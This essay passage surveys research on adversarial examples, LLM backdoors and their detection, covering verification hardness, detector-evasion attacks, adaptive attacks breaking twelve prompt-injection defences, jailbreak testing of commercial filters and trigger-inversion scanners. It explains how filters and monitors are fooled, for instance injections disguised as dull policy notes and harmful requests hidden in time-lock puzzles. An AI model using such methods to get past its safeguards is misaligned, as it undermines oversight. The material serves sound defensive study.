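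A linear classifier shows how large the gap can be. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. It picks one class if this score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The worst change moves every value in whichever direction hurts, which shifts the score by

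3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now toss a coin to decide the direction of each change. Most of the effects cancel out. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The worst-case shift is about 55 times as large. If an image has a score of 0.5, the attacker can easily push it below zero, but a random change would have to be almost 29 standard deviations from the average to do the same. The chance of that is below 10⁻¹⁷⁹, so a tester who only adds random noise will never see the problem.

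Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap in practice. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s got 1.6% of ordinary images wrong, but 99% after they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the direction worst for the classifier. People can still read digits altered this much. They also trained a deeper network on images with random noise of the same size, and it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise. The figure was 89% for a network trained without noise and 18% after adversarial training. They compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail outside it.

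It is less clear that networks are vulnerable because of their number of inputs. Adding inputs to the linear example increases the damage an attacker can do, but it may also make ordinary scores larger and so harder to overturn. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, however many dimensions there are. In its toy problem, each image depends on only two numbers, and infinitely many straight lines separate the two classes perfectly. But Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows. They leave open whether this comes from high-dimensional geometry and the data or from the design of the networks. Neither explanation helps the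 bank detect the weakness through testing. All the lines in the toy problem get the same test score, although some pass much closer to the data than others.

### The odds of hitting a trigger

Testers are also very unlikely to hit a backdoor trigger by accident. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and its backdoor responds only to one exact sequence of three. There are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ such sequences. A tester who tries a million random ones will find the trigger with a probability of about

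10⁶ / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻⁹,

or 1 in 125 million. Longer tests help a little. A random text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, so a million of these texts would raise the probability to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Natural text would probably do worse than random text, because a careful attacker picks words that nobody writes together.

With adversarial examples, the tester can do much better than chance by following the gradient, as an attacker does. This may not work for an exact trigger. Let a, b and c each be 1 if the right token is in the right place and 0 if it isn't. A single unit that computes

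max(0, a + b + c − 2)

gives 1 when all three tokens are right and 0 in every other case. A tester who has found one of the three tokens gets the same output as one who has found none, so there is no trail to follow. Real triggers are often less exact, because a network learns its trigger from examples and may respond to near misses, which gives scanners something to search for.

### Exact verification

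The bank holds the weights, which determine the classifier's output for every possible application, so it could try to prove that no bad input exists instead of guessing. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out that certifying robustness is a case of a general problem called reachability, which is to determine whether any input in an allowed set leads to an output in a bad set. For an image, the allowed inputs are those within the perturbation budget, and the bad outputs are those favouring a wrong class.

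Much of the work on this problem concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which ReLUs were active (receiving a positive number) for the bad input we are looking for, the rest of the network would be linear arithmetic. Linear programming, a standard method, could then quickly find such an input or show that there is none. But n ReLUs can be active or inactive in up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined networks with 300 ReLUs, which have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

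They also stated that the problem is NP-complete. This means that someone with the right hint can quickly confirm that a bad input exists, but nobody knows a method that is quick in every case, and such a method would also solve many other hard problems. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof. They used the list of active ReLUs as the hint instead of the bad input itself, because nobody had shown that the input could always be written down in a reasonable number of digits.

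The proof works by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then "not A" is 1 − A, and "A or B or C" is

1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − C),

which is 1 unless all three letters are 0. The network adds up the clauses, so with three clauses it can output 3 only if the puzzle has a solution. It also needs a part that rules out in-between values such as 0.4, and this was one of the things the original proof got wrong. In the repaired version, this part computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

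Such a network behaves as if it had a backdoor whose trigger is the solution to the puzzle. Anyone who knows the solution can produce the special output at once, while everyone else has to solve the puzzle first, even though they can read all of it in the weights.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, and Bournez and colleagues proved it NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide. Even with a trusted classifier for comparison, the bank would face a hard problem. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that finding an input that two ReLU networks classify differently is also NP-complete.

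These results are about the hardest cases, and the networks people train may be easier. Katz and colleagues found that their method could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made the search at least ten times smaller. They proved several properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, including that it would always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away.

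Verification tools have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools, with 3,618 problems. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, with 18 problems and a total time limit of six hours. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

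A typical problem in such a contest is to prove that no small change to one particular image alters its class. Certified defences against adversarial examples with a fixed budget build on proofs of this kind, but the proofs are much less useful against backdoors. The yellow Post-it that fooled the BadNets road-sign network changes some pixels by far more than 8 brightness steps, so a network could pass every such check and still contain that backdoor. A defender could try to verify the network against every possible sticker of a given size, but that is a far larger set of inputs, and the trigger might not be a sticker.

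A defender who cannot find the exact worst case can still try to bound it. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain that a successful attack gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, and a certificate gives an upper bound. They describe the gap between these bounds as significant even in earlier work on smaller models, and expect it to be wider for language models, which are larger and have a more complicated set of possible inputs.

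### Reading a network's activations

Another way to use the weights is to run the network and try to work out the mechanism behind its behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues tried this in *LLM Forensics* (2026) on two harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes these models continue an English prompt in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German.

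The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activations from a few ingredients. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each dⱼ is a fixed direction, and most of the strengths hⱼ are zero for any given input. Each direction is called a feature. The hope is that single features correspond to things a person can name, which single neurons often don't.

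To measure detection, they checked whether a feature was active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of training text. They scored this with F1, which is 1 only if the feature is active on every prompt with the trigger and on none of the other texts. To measure control, they removed features while the model was writing and checked whether it stopped switching languages. They also added features on prompts without a trigger to see whether the model started switching.

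In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, good detectors were easy to find in the attention component, which moves information between tokens, and in the MLP component, which processes each token separately. They also appeared in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, but only features there gave much control.

One attention feature detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. Yet removing the features selected in that run did not reduce the switch to French, and adding them one at a time to clean prompts produced French at most 1% of the time. In the residual stream, removing the selected features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero. So an auditor can use a feature that is active whenever the trigger appears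 to detect the trigger, but removing that feature may leave the backdoor working.

These tests depended on knowing the trigger. To get closer to a real audit, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. Some of the features in layer 15 could still make clean prompts continue in French (91% of the time) or German (93%). But these autoencoders rebuilt the activations too poorly for a fair removal test. Even with no features removed, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. In layer 26, where the test was valid, removing features lowered the French trigger's success rate from 75% to 39% and the German trigger's from 92% to 39%.

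That is encouraging, but the test was not fully blind because the detection scores still came from prompts with the trigger. The researchers conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still requires examples of the trigger. They also tried a 24-billion-parameter model but could not train the autoencoders reliably.

### What counts as a failure?

Testing, verification and the study of activations all need somebody to define the bad output. A program can easily detect that a model has switched to French, but most of the behaviour that people worry about in language models is harder to recognise.

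For images, a workable definition of an adversarial example is a small change that alters the predicted class. Rando and colleagues note that resistance to such changes is necessary for security but not sufficient. For text, the bad output is usually something "harmful", and researchers often use a second language model to judge whether a reply is. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judging systems count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. The judge may itself be vulnerable to attack. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can also score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful replies. Human judges don't fully solve this, because a non-expert can't easily tell whether bomb instructions would work.

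Backdoors make it even harder to define what to look for. An attacker who backdoors an image classifier usually wants it to output one of a known list of classes, so a defender can check each class in turn. In a language model, the hidden behaviour might be spreading misinformation, or something that no defender has thought of. Comparing the model with a clean version would help, but training a leading model from scratch can cost millions of dollars.

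The title of Rando and colleagues' paper says that adversarial machine learning for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress". They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may achieve little.

One objection they consider is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but say the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful replies under attack. The same distinction between average and worst case applies when the bank tests its loan classifier.

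Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to define what a language model must never say, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This responds to another objection, that stopping jailbreaks could be easier than making image classifiers robust because a language model only has to avoid ever explaining how to build a bomb, while a classifier must label guacamole correctly and also never give that label to a cat.

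Their title is too sweeping, because some attacks on language models have a clear definition of success. The paper's own example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. If the attacker wants the model to send an unauthorised email, a tester can check whether it sent one. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor and the language switches in Gaperon are just as easy to measure.

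Schwinn and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis but see a chance to start afresh. They want researchers to break the problem into smaller parts with measurable goals and to test each kind of harm separately. Some benchmarks, for instance, count copying protected text as a security failure in an overall robustness score, even for models that nobody trained to avoid it. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, so the two groups disagree less than the title suggests. But the behaviours that are easiest to measure, such as writing gibberish or switching to French, are seldom the ones a real attacker would want.

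## How hard is it to recognise an adversarial input?

A defender who can't find adversarial inputs in advance might still catch them as they arrive. A detector only has to detect that somebody has altered a photograph, so that the system can refuse to answer or refer the photograph to a person. This seems much easier than classifying the altered photograph correctly, and by 2017 most attempts to do that had failed, so many researchers turned to detection.

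### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and got past all of them.

Of the ten detectors, one retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, one trained a separate network to sort images into natural and altered, and one trained such a network on the classifier's internal activations. Three more used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. Their designers expected adversarial changes to show up in the late patterns, which hardly vary in natural images. One detector measured the late patterns in the image, another looked for anomalies in the classifier's inner layers, and the third removed the late patterns before classifying the image.

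Two detectors compared distributions. One tested whether a whole batch of images could have come from the same distribution as clean images. The other measured how close the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer were to those of training images with the same label. The last two detectors checked whether the classifier's answer changed, one after switching off random neurons (a technique called dropout) and the other after blurring the image.

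Carlini and Wagner tried three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knows how the defender trained it but has neither the weights nor the same training data. The second and third can mount an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

Their basic attack looks for an x′ that minimises

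‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ is small when the classifier prefers the attacker's target class and c sets the balance between the two terms. To bring in a detector, they merged it with the classifier into one function with an extra class. If Z_F(x)ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i and Z_D(x) is the detector's score, positive when it finds the image suspicious, then the extra class scores

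(Z_D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z_F(x)ᵢ.

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 12, and the merged function outputs that class. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra class gets only 4, and the merged function outputs the classifier's top class. An attacker who uses the same gradient method as before to make the merged function output "cat" therefore fools both networks at once.

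On handwritten digits, the first two detectors caught about 98% of examples from an attacker who didn't know about them. The attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than those needed against an unprotected network. An attacker who trained a copy of the extra-class detector on separate data still succeeded against the original 98% of the time.

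Some detectors failed even when nobody was trying to evade them. The batch test couldn't tell 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The detector that compared images with the training data also failed on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the time the adversarial image looked more typical of its class than the original did. Measuring the late patterns worked on digits, but only because the attack left faint grey marks in the blank border around them. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, which have no such border.

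Dropout did best, catching 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that didn't take it into account. The first adaptive attack failed because 60% of its examples were still detected, and a researcher who stopped there would have reported that the defence worked. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network and attacked them all together, which succeeded 98% of the time. The changes on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large, but a person still couldn't see them.

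Adaptive evaluation is laborious because it has no standard test. Each defence needs its own attack, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose a poor loss function. Carlini and Wagner advise designers to use strong iterative attacks, aim them at the detector as well as the classifier, and test on more than handwritten digits. They also advise publishing code, which had not been done for seven of the ten detectors they examined. They ask designers to report the share of altered images a detector catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones, since a detector that rejected everything would catch every attack.

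### From a detector to a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) gave a more general reason to doubt detectors than the failure of ten of them, which doesn't prove that others must fail. He proved that any good detector can be turned into a good classifier, though that classifier may be very slow.

In his proof, a detector is a classifier that may also answer "reject". It is robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

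- it gives x itself the label y;
- for every input within ε of x, it either answers y or rejects.

Now suppose an attacker takes x, changes it by at most ε/2 and hands over the result, x̂. The defender never sees x. To classify x̂, the defender follows two steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for any input x′ that the detector accepts, and output the label of x′.

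If the first step gives a label, it must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x and the detector may only answer y or reject there. If the procedure reaches the second step, the search is bound to have something to find, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different x′, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

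So x′ is also within ε of x, and since the detector didn't reject it, its label must be y. Every accepted input in the search area has the right label, so the defender doesn't need to recover the original image.

The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect n errors can correct n/2. The reasoning also works in reverse, since a defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector for ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2.

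This classifier is impractical because of the search in step 2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If ε is 8 brightness steps, each value of x̂ can move by up to 4 steps in either direction, which gives 9 options per value and 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. The defender could follow a gradient instead, but that search might get stuck before it reached an accepted image.

Tramèr tested the plausibility of 14 published detectors by working out what the claims for each one implied for classification at half the distance, then comparing the result with the best real classifiers. In 12 of the 14 cases, the implied classifier would have beaten the state of the art, usually by a wide margin. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier achieved 30% at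 that distance. Another paper claimed that its detector withstood changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn a 3 into an 8. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

The implied classifier is extremely slow, and Tramèr accepts that nobody knows whether slow robust classifiers are easy to build. But he points out that adversarial training already makes networks completely robust on their CIFAR-10 training images and falls short on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data more than of computing power. Methods with mathematical guarantees also fit his result closely. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 brightness steps, and a certified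 detector had 37% for changes of up to 8.

Detection is still useful, because doubling the perturbation budget is a real gain. The proof also doesn't apply to adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

### What the data allow and what computers allow

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data is sufficient but the computation would take impossibly long, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argue against the data explanation and prove that the computational one is possible.

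The argument about data starts with a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The trainer tests every candidate against the worst permitted change to each training example and keeps the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the number of examples is proportional to 1,000, which is manageable, but the trainer has to test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) candidates.

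To show that a cleverer trainer can't always avoid testing them all, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task whose examples look like random noise in d dimensions. The two classes are well separated only along a few secret directions, and even there they match the noise on many simple averages. Most standard methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, learn from averages over the data, so they find out almost nothing about these directions. They would need a number of queries exponential in d to find a robust classifier, even for a small perturbation budget, although a simple linear rule classifies unaltered examples well.

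Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the follow-up paper *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for all efficient algorithms, not just those restricted to averages. In its task, a robust classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves.

Both tasks are artificial, and classifying photographs may be nothing like them. Tramèr presumes that human vision copes with small changes to ordinary pictures, which would mean that some efficient process can classify them robustly. He also notes that these hardness results don't carry over to detectors, because a fast detector for either task would imply only a slow robust classifier, which is already known to be possible.

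Computational hardness can also help the defender. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start with any classifier that has adversarial examples and attach a digital signature to each input. A digital signature is a short string that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters an input needs a new signature for it, and forging one is infeasible. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature, so adversarial examples still exist, but no efficient attacker can find them.

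That avoids Tramèr's reduction, because his definition of a robust detector requires that no bad inputs exist within the budget, whether or not anyone could find them. In the full construction, every example has its own fresh pair of keys. The public key is stored in an error-correcting code, so the attacker can't replace it without exceeding the budget. Garg and colleagues also construct a task in which the classifier must always answer and still resists every efficient attacker, although an attacker with unlimited computing power could reduce it to guessing.

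It is hard to see how to apply this to photographs, because the objects in them don't carry signatures. A camera could sign its pictures, which would expose later edits, but the signature would still be valid on a picture of a stop sign with an adversarial sticker on it. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for natural images.

### Twelve defences for language models

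Researchers mostly did not apply the lessons of 2017 to language models. Developers often tested defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 recent defences, using methods adapted to each one.

The researchers used four types of attack. Most of them propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to choose the next prompts. One follows gradients, as in image attacks, but they found this unreliable for text. Another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. A third keeps a pool of prompts and has a language model vary the most promising ones. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 people.

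| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
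| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% and 95% |

Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed prompt injections from a standard set succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

Only six of the defences, the filters and the hidden checks, try to recognise an attack. The filters are small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. Many of the injections that got past them read like dull office notes about company policy, and a filter strict enough to block those would also block many real notes. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions. An automated search beat this check 76% of the time without any information about it, and 95% of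 the time when the search used information about how the check worked.

People still did better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selection of the scenarios, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise developers to try to break their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to try. They also warn against relying on small fixed test sets or on models as judges. Even a good automated attack is only a minimum standard. In their view, an evaluation can show at most that a serious attempt failed to break a defence, which never proves that the defence is robust.

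The success rates aren't comparable between defences, because the researchers evaluated each defence with the test from its own paper. They also deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so the results show that the defences can be broken but not how much computation that takes.

There is also a theoretical limit on prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves it using time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that take at least a set time to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem concerns a model constructed for the proof, and it doesn't cover filters that are as powerful as the model or that can see its internal workings.

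### Detectors tested in 2026

By 2026, detector papers commonly included an adaptive attack. In *USAD* (2026), for instance, the attacker can see both the classifier and the detector, and maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's alarm signal. *GraphRectify* (2026) also ends with attacks that target both. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims to prove that adversarial changes inevitably leave inconsistencies. If such a guarantee held for every change within a useful budget, Tramèr's reduction would turn the detector into a robust, though slow, classifier.

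In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report partial success using a second network, the verifier, to detect adversarial inputs. They leave the classifier unchanged and train the verifier, a copy of it, on adversarial examples designed to fool both. The classifier picks a class for each image, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, compared with 98% to 100% for four older kinds of detector. The verifier wrongly rejected about 5.5% of clean images.

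The detector misses more than half of all attacks, so it hardly solves the problem, but the claim is believable. Tramèr's method adds the classifier's ordinary errors (7%), the false alarms (5.5%) and the missed attacks (57%), which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 30%. Real classifiers had already reached 79% at half the distance, so the claim doesn't imply a breakthrough in robust classification. The improvement comes from training the verifier on attacks against itself, without which 99.8% of attacks went undetected.

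The protection is also narrow. When the attacker could spread the change differently, limited only by a total Euclidean distance of 3, about 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded. That limit also allowed larger changes, since shifting all 3,072 values by 8 steps moves the image a distance of only about 1.7. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure comes from the unfamiliar kind of change and how much from its larger size.

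Other defences try to hinder the search for adversarial examples instead of recognising them. An attacker with only black-box access often uses the model's confidence scores to check whether each small change to the input helps. A defence called AAA distorts these scores so that progress sometimes looks like failure. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) defeated AAA by reversing the direction of the search whenever it stalled, which cut the model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. They also proposed a replacement whose distortion is harder to exploit, and it kept accuracy high in their adaptive tests. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) distort the scores in a way meant to point the attacker in the wrong direction. Neither of these two defences changes which class the model picks, so they don't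 hinder an attacker who uses only the predicted class.

The most thoroughly tested filters protect commercial language models, and they check more than the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activations as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a second, larger classifier, which assesses the reply together with the request. An earlier version assessed replies on their own and missed some harmful ones whose meaning was clear only alongside the request.

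Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, which here means a single method that gets all eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The company's older system had shown 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the new one would have shown three or four. Finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. On real traffic, the new system flagged only 0.05% of queries.

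Other testers try to measure that effort. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI searched for prompts that got past a model's safeguards more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the two weaker models each cost less than $300 to break. For the other two, the test gives only a minimum cost for an attacker using the same methods. The test also measures all of a model's safeguards together, including its training to refuse.

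In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It had also found weaknesses in every system it tested. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so some of that effort no longer has to come from experts.

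## How well can planted backdoors be found in practice?

Filters like these do nothing until an attack arrives. Someone who has downloaded a network, or got one back from a contractor, would rather know before using it whether it contains a backdoor and what triggers it. They usually have the weights and a few clean examples, but they don't have the training data or know what to look for.

### Neural Cleanse

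Much of the work on finding backdoors builds on *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 method for image classifiers by Wang, Yao and colleagues. Suppose a small sticker makes a network classify any road sign as a speed-limit sign. Then one small change is enough to make the network answer "speed limit" for every image, while making it answer "yield" for every image takes a much larger change. A defender can therefore look for a label that takes a suspiciously small change to reach, without knowing anything about the sticker.

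The search uses a pattern Δ, which is a full-size image of colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how much of it the pattern covers. Applying them to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

To test a label t, the defender adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise

Σ L(θ, x′, t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term falls as the network becomes surer that the altered images belong to t. The second is a penalty on size, where |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a fully covered pixel counts as 1 and a half-covered one as 0.5. Without the penalty, the search could simply paint over the whole picture. The defender adjusts λ along the way so that the pattern shrinks but still works on more than 99% of the images.

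Repeating this for every label gives a list of sizes, and the remaining step is to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues measure the spread of the list by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. They then compute

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

and flag any label that is below the median and has an index above 2. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. If the median size is 60, the MAD is 8 and one label needs a pattern of only 20, its index is 40 / 11.86, or about 3.4, so the defender flags it. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well here, because the abnormal label would shift both of them and partly hide itself.

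Wang and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. The method also identified the right label each time, although in a network that recognised 1,283 people it wrongly flagged 23 others. Checking every label of that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours when the researchers abandoned unpromising labels early.

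The recovered patterns worked at least as well as the planted triggers but often looked different. In four networks whose planted trigger was a white square in the corner, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner, though in one of them its size was only 171, compared with 576 for the square. In the other two networks, whose triggers were designed to excite particular neurons, the recovered patterns appeared in a different part of the image and were six and eleven times smaller than the planted ones.

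Neural Cleanse misses triggers that break its assumptions. A trigger made of faint noise over the whole image needs a large mask, so its label doesn't stand out. If the attacker plants backdoors for 30 of 43 road signs, the median mask size becomes small and none of the 30 looks unusual. If a trigger works only on stop signs, the search may not find a small pattern that works on every image. The defender can search each pair of true and false labels separately, but 43 signs make 1,806 pairs. Some triggers, such as a hat, aren't a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Finding a small pattern also doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because such patterns can occur naturally.

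### Why text is harder to search

Trigger inversion depends on two properties of image classifiers that language models lack. First, the search can adjust a mask gradually, from covering 40% of a pixel to covering 41%, but it has to change a prompt by whole tokens, with only a rough idea of what each change will do. Second, an image classifier has a short list of labels to try. A language model's backdoor could produce any text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens.

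Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that when a search looks for the trigger and the output together, the loss fluctuates too much for it to settle on either. The trigger must also work across many prompts, which constrains the search further.

A scanner called BAIT searches for the attacker's planted output, not the trigger. As a side effect of poisoning, a model trained on many copies of the attacker's sentence tends to complete it when given the first token, whatever the prompt was about. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts. The continuations usually differ from prompt to prompt, but they should all be the same after the first token of the planted sentence. This takes about 50,000 trials instead of 10⁴⁷.

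Yan and colleagues found that BAIT works poorly on models that write code. Ordinary code is repetitive, so a token such as "month" leads to the same list of months every time and sets off a false alarm. But an attacker's insecure code may contain different file and variable names each time, making it too varied for BAIT to detect. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the right first token, it recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

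Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code, ignoring names, then uses a language model to check whether the recurring part contains a particular security flaw. It reached an F1 of about 0.98 on 117 models, but the defender has to specify which flaws to look for. That is reasonable for software, where people keep catalogues of known flaws, but there is no such catalogue of everything a chatbot might do wrong.

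### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Knowing a backdoor's output helps less than one might expect in finding its trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 outputs. One trigger was the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", which made the model write a command that alters a Linux system file. Competitors received all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights before and after the tampering, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

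Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe how their team won one of the tracks. Their search, which resembled HotFlip, used the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tried them, kept the best and repeated the process. In their own tests, it found a string that produced the required output every time.

Almost none of these strings were the planted triggers. The competition scored how closely each answer resembled a real trigger. Random text scored 14% to 16% because some tokens matched by chance, and no team scored above 17%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives similar figures for the smaller of the two models used, with substitute triggers working about 99% of the time.

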